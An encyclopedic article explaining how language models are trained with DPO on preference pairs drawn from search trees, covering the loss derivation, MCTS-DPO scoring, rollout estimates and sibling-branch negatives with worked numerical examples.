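# Training language models on preference pairs from search trees, with graded labels and sibling-branch negatives

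## Preference losses and search trees

Preference training on search trees is a method for improving a language model at tasks that take several steps, such as solving a mathematics problem or operating a website. The model explores alternative continuations from the same point in a task, a scoring procedure rates these branches, and a training algorithm trains the model to produce the better branch more often and the worse one less often. The method combines earlier work on game-playing programs that learned from their own look-ahead with earlier work on fine-tuning chatbots on comparisons between pairs of answers.

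A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. The model's probability for a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens in it. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its choices through rewards, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model in training is a policy because, in any context, it assigns probabilities to what it could write or do next.

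The training data are *preference pairs*, each made up of two continuations of the same context, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. For a chatbot, the context is usually a user's question, and a person or another model picks the better of two answers. Agents, which are models that act on websites or other software, can also supply pairs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training such models, describes an agent that fills in web forms while a checker passes or fails every action. Two attempts reach the same page with the same goal, but one sets the priority field to High, as the goal requires, and the other sets it to Low. The attempts are identical up to that point, so the pair isolates a single decision.

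### Searching, then training

A *search tree* holds the partial solutions that a search has explored for one problem. The root is the problem, and every other node extends its parent by one step. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) represents a node as the reasoning written so far, and a child node adds one more step, which is a short run of tokens. *Siblings* are nodes with the same parent, so they are alternative next steps from the same context. The *shared prefix* of two branches is everything they have in common before they diverge. A *rollout* is a continuation from a node to the end of the task, where a checker can grade the outcome.

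Two siblings make a natural preference pair. A *step pair* contains only the two diverging steps, while a *branch pair* also contains what follows each of them. *BranPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for agents with long tasks, uses whole continuations. A good and a bad ending from the same fixed prefix form an implicit preference pair, conditioned on that prefix.

When a model makes a single attempt, it commits to one choice at every step, and a poor early choice can spoil everything after it. Search avoids this commitment by trying several choices and keeping the best. In its simplest form, best-of-N sampling, there is no tree. The model writes N complete answers and a scorer picks one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found this a strong baseline for dialogue, with quality levelling off at around 128 answers per question, but judged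 it impractical because it requires generating N answers for every query.

Besides requiring a lot of compute, a search finds strong actions only from the position where it starts. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that it learns nothing that carries over to other positions, whereas a neural network can generalise across them. Training a network on search results is meant to improve its single attempts, including on problems that nobody has searched. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the search as a slow expert and the network as a fast apprentice. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network then guides the next search.

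The best-known precedent for this loop is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its network guided a tree search over moves. Training then moved the network's move probabilities closer to those the search returned, and the updated network played the next games.

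Xie and colleagues applied the loop to language models, using preference pairs instead of move probabilities. In each round, they use the current policy to build a search tree for every problem in a batch. At each depth, they choose one parent and pair its highest-valued and lowest-valued children, so a tree of depth T yields T step pairs. They train on those pairs and start the next round with the new policy.

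### From a comparison to a loss

Training needs a number to reduce, called a loss, and a comparison is not yet a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. It gives every item a hidden score, here a reward $r$, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores. For continuations $y_1$ and $y_2$ of a context $x$,

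$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that the better item wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same formula with a different scale.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the main motivations for the model and adds a formal one, which is that Bradley–Terry maximises a measure of simplicity for paired-comparison models under plausible constraints. This is a good reason to start with the model, but weaker evidence that human raters, let alone the scores in a search tree, follow its formula.

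Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, has two stages. It first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that gets high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, replaces both stages with a single loss on the policy. Their derivation has four steps.

It begins with the objective that RLHF already had, reward minus a penalty for drifting:

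$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over continuations sampled from the policy, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

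This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all continuations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$.

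Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. The third step gets around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \dfrac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term on the right, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, is the *implicit reward* of a continuation.

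Finally, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference of two rewards matters there, and both continuations have the same context, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute. With $y_w$ for the preferred continuation and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss on a pair is the negative log-probability of the observed preference:

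$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

The cancellation requires both continuations to share the context $x$. Siblings in a tree always do, because $x$ is the problem plus every step down to their parent. When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred continuation and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

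Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Later comparisons have mostly favored reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised in September 2026) ranks DPO and its relatives slightly behind reinforcement learning. He attributes their continued use to their simplicity, because they require no reward model to serve and no sampling during training, and they allow quick experiments with the data. He thinks the data usually matter more than the choice of algorithm.

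### Three siblings

This example illustrates the formulas, and the later comparisons reuse its numbers. Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the shared first step writes the sum out in a row. There are three possible next steps. Sibling A pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Sibling B adds the numbers in blocks of ten, which works but allows for arithmetic errors. Sibling C multiplies 100 by 100, a mistake the model seldom recovers from. Each sibling has a *graded label*, or utility, which measures how good the branch is and serves as the reward. The example uses $\beta = 0.5$.

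| Sibling | Utility | Reference probability | Reference probability × exp(utility/β) | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.21 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The fourth column sums to about 2.82, which is $Z$, and dividing each of its entries by $Z$ gives the last column. Average utility rises from 0.41 under the reference policy to 0.62 under the ideal one.

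The ideal policy still takes the bad step C more than a fifth of the time because the objective penalises divergence from the reference policy. A policy that always chose A would have a utility of 0.9, but its KL divergence from the reference would be $\log 5$, about 1.61, and subtracting half of that leaves 0.10. The ideal policy scores 0.52 on the same objective, and the unchanged reference policy scores 0.41. "Ideal" therefore means the best compromise between utility and divergence at this value of $\beta$, which is some way from the best behaviour.

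A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal policy chooses A 93% of the time. When $\beta$ is 1, the three probabilities are 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, and C, the worst step, remains the most likely. The ideal policy depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the utilities, so doubling every utility has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *SP^2DPO* (2026) notes that $\beta$ scales the log-ratio margin in the loss. To separate A from C by an implicit reward of 0.8, their utility gap, the policy must shift the log of their probability ratio by 1.6 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by 8 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

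Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work out when the worse continuation stays ahead. For A and C their relation reads

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(C)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)} + \frac{0.9 - 0.1}{\beta}.$$

The reference term is $-0.92$, so A is more likely than C only if $\beta$ is below about 0.87. At $\beta = 0.5$ the sum is 0.68, which makes A about twice as likely as C, as in the table.

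Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO rests on a hidden assumption that the ideal policy ranks the preferred continuation first. Where this assumption fails, they argue, DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives, although they grant that RLHF can also end with a policy that favours the rejected continuation when that is the best trade-off between reward and penalty. None of the four steps above uses the assumption, so their conclusion is open to dispute. Their practical warning still holds. DPO measures progress relative to the reference policy, so a falling loss does not by itself show that the better branch has become the more likely one. For example, if training moves A from 0.2 to 0.3 and C from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.55, but the model still prefers the wrong step.

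### What the designer has to choose

The example took the utilities as given. In practice, someone has to choose how to estimate them. The estimate can be the share of rollouts that reach a correct answer, a scoring model's output, or the running averages of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches more. Any error in the utilities carries over into the training data. If a scorer gave A a utility of 0.5, the preference between A and B would be reversed, and DPO would have no way to detect the error.

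The designer must next choose which branches to pair. Three siblings give three pairs, with *utility gaps* of 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.8 for A over C. Scoring errors are least likely to reverse the pair with the widest gap, but a designer who keeps only A over C has no pair that teaches the model to tell a good step from a fairly good one. The designer must also decide whether to train on the diverging steps alone or also on everything that follows them.

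Plain DPO takes a *binary label*, which records only which branch is better, so it treats A over B and A over C the same way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gaps in these two pairs should correspond to preferences of 57% and 69%. If the tree always marks A as the winner, the labels amount to a preference of 100% in both cases, and the loss keeps falling as the policy moves past the ideal one. Graded losses take the size of the gap into account.

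*ELMER* (2026), a language model for evolutionary search, gives one answer to each of the three questions. It scores a parent's children by how strongly their behaviour changes, and each training request specifies a strength of change. The preferred child is closest to the request, and the rejected child is a sibling from outside the requested category. A filter drops pairs whose behaviour differs too little, leaving 14,735 training pairs from 6,369 parents. The loss is DPO with $\beta = 0.3$ and an offset that grows with the separation between the two children, up to a cap that keeps extreme pairs from dominating the update.

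## How branches get their scores

Monte Carlo tree search scores branches while choosing which ones to explore. It keeps running statistics for every node, uses them to choose a path down the tree, and updates them when the path ends. Xie and colleagues released the code for their version as MCTS-DPO.

### One cycle of the search

Let $s$ be a node and $a$ a candidate next step that leads to the child $s'$. The search stores $Q(s,a)$, its current estimate of the value of taking step $a$ from $s$, and $N(s)$, the number of visits to $s$. Starting from the root, it moves to whichever child has the highest value of

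$$Q(s,a) + c\; p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}.$$

This is the PUCT rule, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees". The first term favours steps that have done well so far. The second, weighted by the constant $c$, favours steps that are probable under the policy but rarely tried in the search. Here $p$ is the policy's probability for the step, with a length penalty to discourage overlong reasoning.

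At a leaf, the policy samples new candidate steps. On mathematics problems it samples five at the first step and three at later ones, each at most 64 tokens long. Every new node gets a reward with two parts:

$$R(s) = O(s) + C(s).$$

The outcome term $O$ is 1 for a finished solution with the correct answer, −1 for a finished solution with a wrong answer, and 0 for an unfinished solution. To compute the confidence term $C$, a prompt shows the model the solution so far and two options, (A) correct and (B) incorrect. $C$ is the probability the model assigns to A. The reward for a step is the change in $R$ that it produces, $r(s,a) = R(s') - R(s)$.

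The search keeps selecting and expanding until a solution is complete or too long. It then works back up to the root, updating each node on the path:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')}, \qquad N(s) \leftarrow N(s)+1.$$

$V(s)$ is the value of a node, an average over its children weighted by their visits, and $\gamma$ discounts rewards that lie further ahead.

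### A backup in numbers

The three siblings from the sum of 1 to 100 show how this works when $\gamma$ is 1. Suppose the model's confidence in their unfinished parent is 0.5, so $R$ is 0.5 there. Sibling A, which pairs the first number with the last, raises the confidence to 0.7 and has a reward of 0.2.

The search has passed through A three times. Two visits took a final step to the correct answer, with confidence 0.9. That ending has $R = 1.9$, so the final step earns $1.9 - 0.7 = 1.2$. One visit took a different final step to a wrong answer, with confidence 0.2. There $R = -0.8$, and the step earns −1.5. Nothing follows a finished solution, so its $V$ is 0, and the backup gives

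$$V(A) = \frac{2 \times 1.2 + 1 \times (-1.5)}{3} = 0.3, \qquad Q(s,A) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.$$

Suppose also that C's only visit ended in an equally bad wrong answer, so its $Q$ is −1.3, and that B has not been visited, so its $Q$ is still 0. With $c = 2$, four visits in total and the reference probabilities from the earlier table, the PUCT values are 0.7 for A, 1.2 for B and −0.3 for C. The search visits B next, even though A has a higher $Q$.

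The confidence in A has no effect on the result because, without discounting, the intermediate rewards cancel and $Q$ equals the average $R$ of the endings (here 1.0) minus the $R$ of the parent. The weights matter more, and they reflect where the search went, which can differ from what the policy would write. If the policy took each of the two final steps half the time, the expected value of A would be 0.05. The backup gives 0.5 because the search returned to the better ending.

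Xie and colleagues run five iterations per step, so a child's $Q$ can be based on only one or two visits. Even with so few iterations, collecting the pairs takes about two minutes per problem, and one pass over their 24,000 mathematics problems takes about 30 days on a single A100 GPU. They could usually stop after using 30% of the data.

Small token budgets hurt this kind of search in particular. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested a Monte Carlo method on 500 competition problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method reached a complete answer, right or wrong, on only 26% of the problems with 3,000 tokens per problem, and on 69% with 10,000. They attribute the slow start to value estimates that remain noisy until enough rollouts have finished.

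*FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler backup, scoring each node by its wins divided by its visits. It also keeps the steps written during rollouts as new nodes, whereas standard tree search discards them. On hard English-language problems, FastMCTS produced 5.9 correct solutions per problem from about 26,000 tokens, compared with 3.5 from about 28,000 tokens for independent sampling.

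### Five sources of a score

MCTS-DPO combines a program's check of the answer with the model's confidence. Designers can also use each source alone, or replace it with another.

| Source | What it measures | Cost for one branch | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout success rate | How often the continuing policy finishes correctly | Several full continuations | Graded as a share, binary as "any success" |
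| Program that checks the final state | Whether, or how far, a finished attempt meets the goal | Very little, once someone has supplied the answer or the rules | Binary or graded |
| Trained value model | A prediction of the success rate | One pass through a network, after costly training | Graded |
| Self-evaluation | The policy's own confidence in the solution so far | One short pass, with no second model | Graded |
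| Judge model | Another model's verdict on the step | One pass through a model that is often larger, and more if it reasons first | Usually binary |

A program gives the most direct evidence of a branch's quality, but usually only at the end. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with a reference. For agents, the environment can score the result. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses WebShop, a simulated store where an agent must buy a product that fits a description. The store returns a reward between 0 and 1 for the purchase, and the search assigns a fixed negative reward to any rollout that runs out of steps. A node's value is the plain average of the rewards from visits that passed through it.

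Rollouts score an unfinished branch by continuing it to the end, so that the program can check the result. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn $n$ rollouts into a label. Soft estimation uses the share of rollouts that succeed, and hard estimation gives a 1 if any rollout succeeds. The hard label depends heavily on $n$. A branch with a true success rate of 0.1 gets a 1 57% of the time with 8 rollouts and almost always with 64.

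Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) nevertheless got better results from hard labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, once they had filtered out doubtful examples. They were training a process reward model, a network that scores single steps, to recognise mistakes. Hard labels lose too much information for choosing between siblings. With 8 rollouts, branches with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 would both get a 1 more than 99.9% of the time.

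Rollout scores can also be checked against step-by-step rules where these exist. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) compared rollout scores on WebShop with rules that grade each page the agent visits, and found the scores up to 82% accurate. Accuracy depended on the number of samples and the model that produced them.

A value model predicts a branch's score without running rollouts. *LiteSearch* (2024) builds one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by adding a layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training moves this number towards 1 at every step of a solution that ended correctly and towards 0 at every step of one that did not. *TPPO* (2026) points out that the critic in PPO, also a value model, estimates the same quantity as a rollout average.

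Rollout estimates and critic estimates have different kinds of errors. *VinePPO* (2024), a variant of PPO that replaces the critic with rollouts, compared both with accurate reference values. Rollout estimates were unbiased, and 70–90% of them fell within 0.05 of the reference value throughout training. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%. It often gave high values to states with almost no chance of success, and it did worse at later steps, where the text was less like its training data.

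Self-evaluation needs no extra model, but in MCTS-DPO it relies on the reference answer, which Xie and colleagues include in the evaluation prompt. On the MATH competition problems, good solutions received higher confidence than bad ones 77% of the time with the reference answer and 48% without it, where chance is 50%. The confidence term is therefore closer to marking with an answer key than to independent judgement. It also adds little to the search itself. Before any preference training, search guided by outcomes alone solved 84.4% of grade-school problems, and adding self-evaluation raised this to 85.8%.

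A judge model assesses the step as written. Zhang and colleagues compared judging with rollouts by labeling the same 860,000 solutions both ways and training a process reward model on each set of labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the model trained on judge labels scored 46.5 and the one trained on rollout labels scored 40.1. A third model, trained on a smaller set of human labels, scored 56.5. The order reversed when the models had to pick the best of eight complete answers, though their scores were within a point of each other. Rollout labels seem better suited to predicting which solutions will end well, and judge labels to finding errors.

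A scoring method can also combine these categories. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge on step labels that come from verified final answers, so its verdicts partly reflect what rollouts measure.

### The score depends on who continues

A rollout score measures how good a step is for the policy that continues from it. Suppose sibling A groups the numbers from 1 to 100 into 50 pairs that each sum to 101, but the policy usually gets the multiplication wrong. A would then have a low success rate, and the clumsier sibling B could score higher than A, even though A contains no error.

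*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined such cases by comparing rollout labels with human ones. When the model continuing the solution was weak on a problem, it often failed even from correct steps, so the labels placed the first error too early. A strong model repaired flawed steps and still reached the right answer, so the labels placed the error too late. *GenPRM* (2025) addresses the weak-model case by varying the number of rollouts with the difficulty of the problem.

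Ding and colleagues also correct each step's score by dividing its success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. This makes labels from different models more comparable, but it can erase a preference between siblings. If the model solves the whole problem 60% of the time, sibling steps with success rates of 90% and 60% both score 1.

The dependence carries over to value models trained on rollouts. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a predicted score $\hat r$ into two parts:

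$$\hat r - q_2 = (\hat r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

Here $q_1$ is the true success rate of the policy that produced the training labels, and $q_2$ is the true success rate of the policy now using the score. Better training can only shrink the first part. When Qiao and colleagues tested their scorer with a weaker policy, its predictions were too high on average.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, also found that a widely used scorer from Zhang and colleagues overestimates success. On a standard set of competition problems, its scores differed from the actual success rate by 0.10 on average for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.28 for a much weaker Llama model. Some of this gap arises because Zhang and colleagues trained the scorer to recognise correct steps rather than predict success rates, and a correct step should get a high score even if a weak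 model cannot finish the problem from it.

One view is that a step's correctness is a fixed fact, and that future success is a poor measure of it. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue instead that a step should earn credit for raising the chance of a correct final answer, even if the step is trivial or repetitive, because a correct answer is the aim. They measure the change in that chance under a separate policy, the prover, which should be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails from every step and a very strong one succeeds from every step, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad.

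If a policy succeeds 10% of the time from one step and 30% from its sibling, the gap is 20 percentage points. A prover that makes four attempts with that policy and keeps any correct one succeeds 34% and 76% of the time from those steps, which roughly doubles the gap. With 32 attempts, the rates are 97% and nearly 100%, and the gap almost disappears.

Scoring with the current policy makes sense for preference training, because that policy will have to finish the solution. But training can then make a sound step less likely only because the model cannot yet use it. Xie and colleagues rebuild their trees every round, so such a step can score higher once the model learns to continue from it, if the policy still samples it.

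### How many rollouts are enough

Each rollout either succeeds or fails. If the true success rate is $p$, a single result has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent rollouts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Rollouts | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Halving the error in a branch's estimated score takes four times as many rollouts. Eight rollouts is a common choice. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting estimates crude but doubt that more precision would justify the extra computation. Ding and colleagues point out that 8 rollouts at each of 10 steps already requires 80 continuations for one solution.

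If sibling branches A and B have true success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and each is scored with eight rollouts, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.20, against a true gap of 0.3. B scores higher than A in about 4% of cases, and the two tie in another 8%. With one rollout each, they tie 58% of the time.

The formula measures only chance variation, not error from a continuing policy that is unsuited to the task. It does not apply directly to a $Q$ value, because the search chooses its visits based on earlier results. A perfect record also looks more certain than it is, since a branch with a true success rate of 0.9 succeeds in all eight rollouts 43% of the time.

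### What a score of 0.6 means

If a branch's score is a success rate, 0.6 means that the continuing policy finishes correctly three times in five. In the WebShop tree of Zhai and colleagues, the same score could come from an agent that earns a partial reward of 0.6 on every purchase. If the penalty for running out of steps were −1, it could also come from an agent that earns the full reward of 1 in 80% of its attempts and runs out of steps in the rest.

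In MCTS-DPO, without discounting, $Q$ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, and it depends on the model's confidence in the parent. Suppose correct endings have an $R$ of 1.9 and wrong ones −0.8, as in the example above. A $Q$ of 0.6 then means that 70% of the visits ended correctly if the model's confidence in the parent was 0.5, but 59% if it was 0.2. In a tree that Xie and colleagues show for a science question, the final two siblings have $Q$ values of 0.71 and −0.45, a difference of 1.16, whereas two success rates can differ by at most 1. The policy had given the two steps almost equal probabilities, 0.38 and 0.39.

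A judge's score of 0.6 may be the probability it assigns to the word "correct". The score rates only the step as written, so a judge can give 0.95 to a step from which the policy nearly always fails. Zhang and colleagues found that judged scores and rollout scores are best combined differently over a whole solution. Multiplying the judged scores or taking the lowest works best, because a single wrong step invalidates a proof. For rollout scores, the last step's score works best, because each score already reflects how often the policy goes on to succeed.

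Comparing siblings removes part of the problem because they share a parent, so whatever the formula subtracts for the parent cancels in the difference between their scores. These terms need not cancel for steps from different parents. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, ranking by $Q$ keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, because it started from a promising state, and drops one that raised the chance by 0.20 from a poor state.

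Even between siblings, the scale of the scores matters for a graded loss, which uses the size of the gap as well as the order. Park and colleagues note that scores can be stretched or squeezed without changing their ranking, and Zhai and colleagues likewise trust their $Q$ estimates more for ranking actions than for measuring them. A gap of 0.3 means 30 more successes in every 100 attempts if the scores are success rates, but about 11 more between two MCTS-DPO siblings with the endings above.

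## Drawing negatives from sibling branches

A scored tree contains far more possible pairs than anyone trains on. A parent with five children has ten sibling pairs, and many of them compare steps of nearly equal value. Every method therefore needs a pairing rule for choosing the preferred branch and the rejected branch (the negative) and discarding the rest.

### Why a sibling makes a useful negative

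If a preference pair consists of two complete solutions that the model wrote independently, one right and one wrong, they differ from the first line onwards. The only mistake in the wrong solution may be in the seventh step, and its first six steps may even be better than those of the right one, but the label applies to the whole text. The model has to learn from many such pairs which differences mattered. Sibling steps in a search tree share the same problem and the same earlier steps, so if one leads to better results, the cause is either the step itself or chance in what came after it.

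Siblings also tend to be mistakes the policy actually makes, because in most methods the policy generated them. Xie and colleagues prove that this matters in an idealised case where a prompt has one best response and $n$ worse ones, the labels are always right, and training always brings the loss to zero. Suppose the pairs come from a fixed source that produces a certain bad response with probability at most $\epsilon$, while the current policy produces it with probability at least $c$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon M$ over $M$ rounds, some policy with zero loss still gives the best response a probability of at most $1-c$, because the data almost never contained the bad response and so training did not lower its probability. If each round samples from the latest policy instead, more than $n+1$ rounds are enough to put all the probability on the best response. This guarantee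 does not hold in practice, where labels contain errors and losses do not reach zero, but the argument for sampling negatives from the current policy still applies.

Game-playing programs learned from siblings long before language models did. In the late 1980s, Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* taught a neural network to choose backgammon moves by comparing them, whereas an earlier network had learned to give each move a score. The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro had played both sides. For each position, the network learned to prefer the move he chose over each of the roughly 20 other legal moves. He argued that experts compare moves rather than give them absolute scores, and that a network needs bad moves in its training data or it will rate everything highly.

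The network had two mirrored halves. Each half gave one board position a single score, and the output depended on the difference between the two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. On the largest and hardest category of positions, agreement with Tesauro's own choices rose from 58% to 65%, with about 300 weights instead of 8,000. The win rate against Gammontool, a conventional backgammon program, rose from 59% to 64%.

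A move the expert passed over may still be good, but this rule makes it a negative. If a position has two good moves, the rule treats the second-best the same as the worst. The language-model methods have the same weakness.

### Siblings that the search passed over

In 2024, Zhang, Du and colleagues, in *Chain of Preference Optimization* (CPO), applied much the same rule to language models, with a search in the expert's place:

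1. From the current partial solution, sample ten possible next steps.
2. Ask the model several times whether each step is "likely" or "impossible" as a help towards the answer. Count these verdicts as 10 and 1, and average them.
3. Keep the five best steps, extend them in the same way, and continue until the search reaches an answer and selects a path.
4. At every parent on that path, pair the step on the path with each sibling off it.

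The procedure needs no reference answers. Zhang, Du and colleagues tested it on seven datasets of factual questions, fact checking and arithmetic, with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Accuracy averaged 4.3 points higher than with plain chain-of-thought, in which the untrained model reasons along a single path. It was 2.7 points higher than after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the selected paths without negatives. The trained models roughly matched the full search in accuracy, and the search took more than 50 times as long per question. All three models date from 2023, so these gains are mainly of historical interest.

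The scores in step 2 guide the search, but the selected path determines which step is preferred in each pair. In an example from Zhang, Du and colleagues, the step on the path has a score of 23, and a sibling with a score of 32 becomes a negative. They compared this rule with two stricter ones, which accept only lower-scoring siblings or only the lowest-scoring one as negatives. The results hardly differed, and they concluded that the selected path is a better guide than the intermediate scores. The evidence for this is thin, because all three rules take the preferred step from the path. The test shows mainly that the choice of negative made little difference for one 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset.

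That dataset, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions. Using a full set of negatives instead of none raised accuracy from 30.4% to 32.0%, a difference of about two questions. With training pairs from fewer than 80 questions, the model did worse than before training, which Zhang, Du and colleagues attributed to overfitting. They also compared step pairs with pairs of whole paths. That comparison concerns the loss, so the next section covers it.

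In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a compiler checks every step of a proof and can confirm that a step was bad. Each step is a command called a tactic. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) searches for proofs by repeatedly extending the partial proof that is most probable under the policy. Once the search completes a proof, each state along it can supply preference pairs, with the tactic the proof used as the preferred step and a sibling that caused a compiler error as the negative. Siblings that Lean accepted but the proof did not use are left out. This avoids the weakness in Tesauro's rule, since some of those tactics may also lead to a proof.

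DPO raised the share of proved theorems only slightly on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems written in Lean, from 64.58% to 64.98% with 64 search passes per problem and from 70.38% to 70.83% with 2,048. Results at a given number of passes varied over a range of 3 to 4 points, so gains of less than half a point could easily be noise, although Xin and colleagues report that the DPO model was consistently ahead. The gain may be small because the search already drops a tactic as soon as Lean rejects it. Training the policy to make fewer errors wastes fewer samples, but it doesn't teach the policy to choose between two legal tactics. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (2025) describes the successor system, which uses reinforcement learning and treats the proof as a multi-turn interaction in which the policy submits tactics and the compiler returns the new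 state.

### The highest score against the lowest

MCTS-DPO ignores the final path and relies on the $Q$ values. Its rule has to choose a parent as well as a pair:

1. At each depth of the tree, multiply every parent's visit count by the range of its children's visit counts.
2. Choose the parent with the largest product.
3. Pair its highest-$Q$ child with its lowest-$Q$ child.

Suppose one parent has 12 visits, and its children have 8, 3 and 1. The range of the children's visits is 7, and multiplying it by the parent's visits gives 84. Another parent at the same depth has 10 visits, and its children have 4, 3 and 3, so the range is 1 and the product is 10. The rule takes its pair from the first parent, which has more visits and a clearer favorite among its children. It takes no pair from the second parent, even if one of that parent's children is a serious mistake.

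Xie and colleagues applied this to Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.9% to 34.7% on the harder MATH problems. On ARC-C, a set of science questions, it rose by 15.8 points to 76.4%. For tasks such as MATH, where the starting policy was weak, they also trained on steps from the reference solutions, so sibling comparisons may not explain the whole gain there.

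*Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili et al., 2026) uses the same best-against-worst rule with a score that comes from a formula. The task is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which means deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Cube-and-conquer solvers split a hard formula into two cases, one where a chosen variable is true and one where it is false, and repeat this until an ordinary solver can finish each case. A poor choice of variable leaves two cases almost as hard as the original. The policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, learns to pick the variable.

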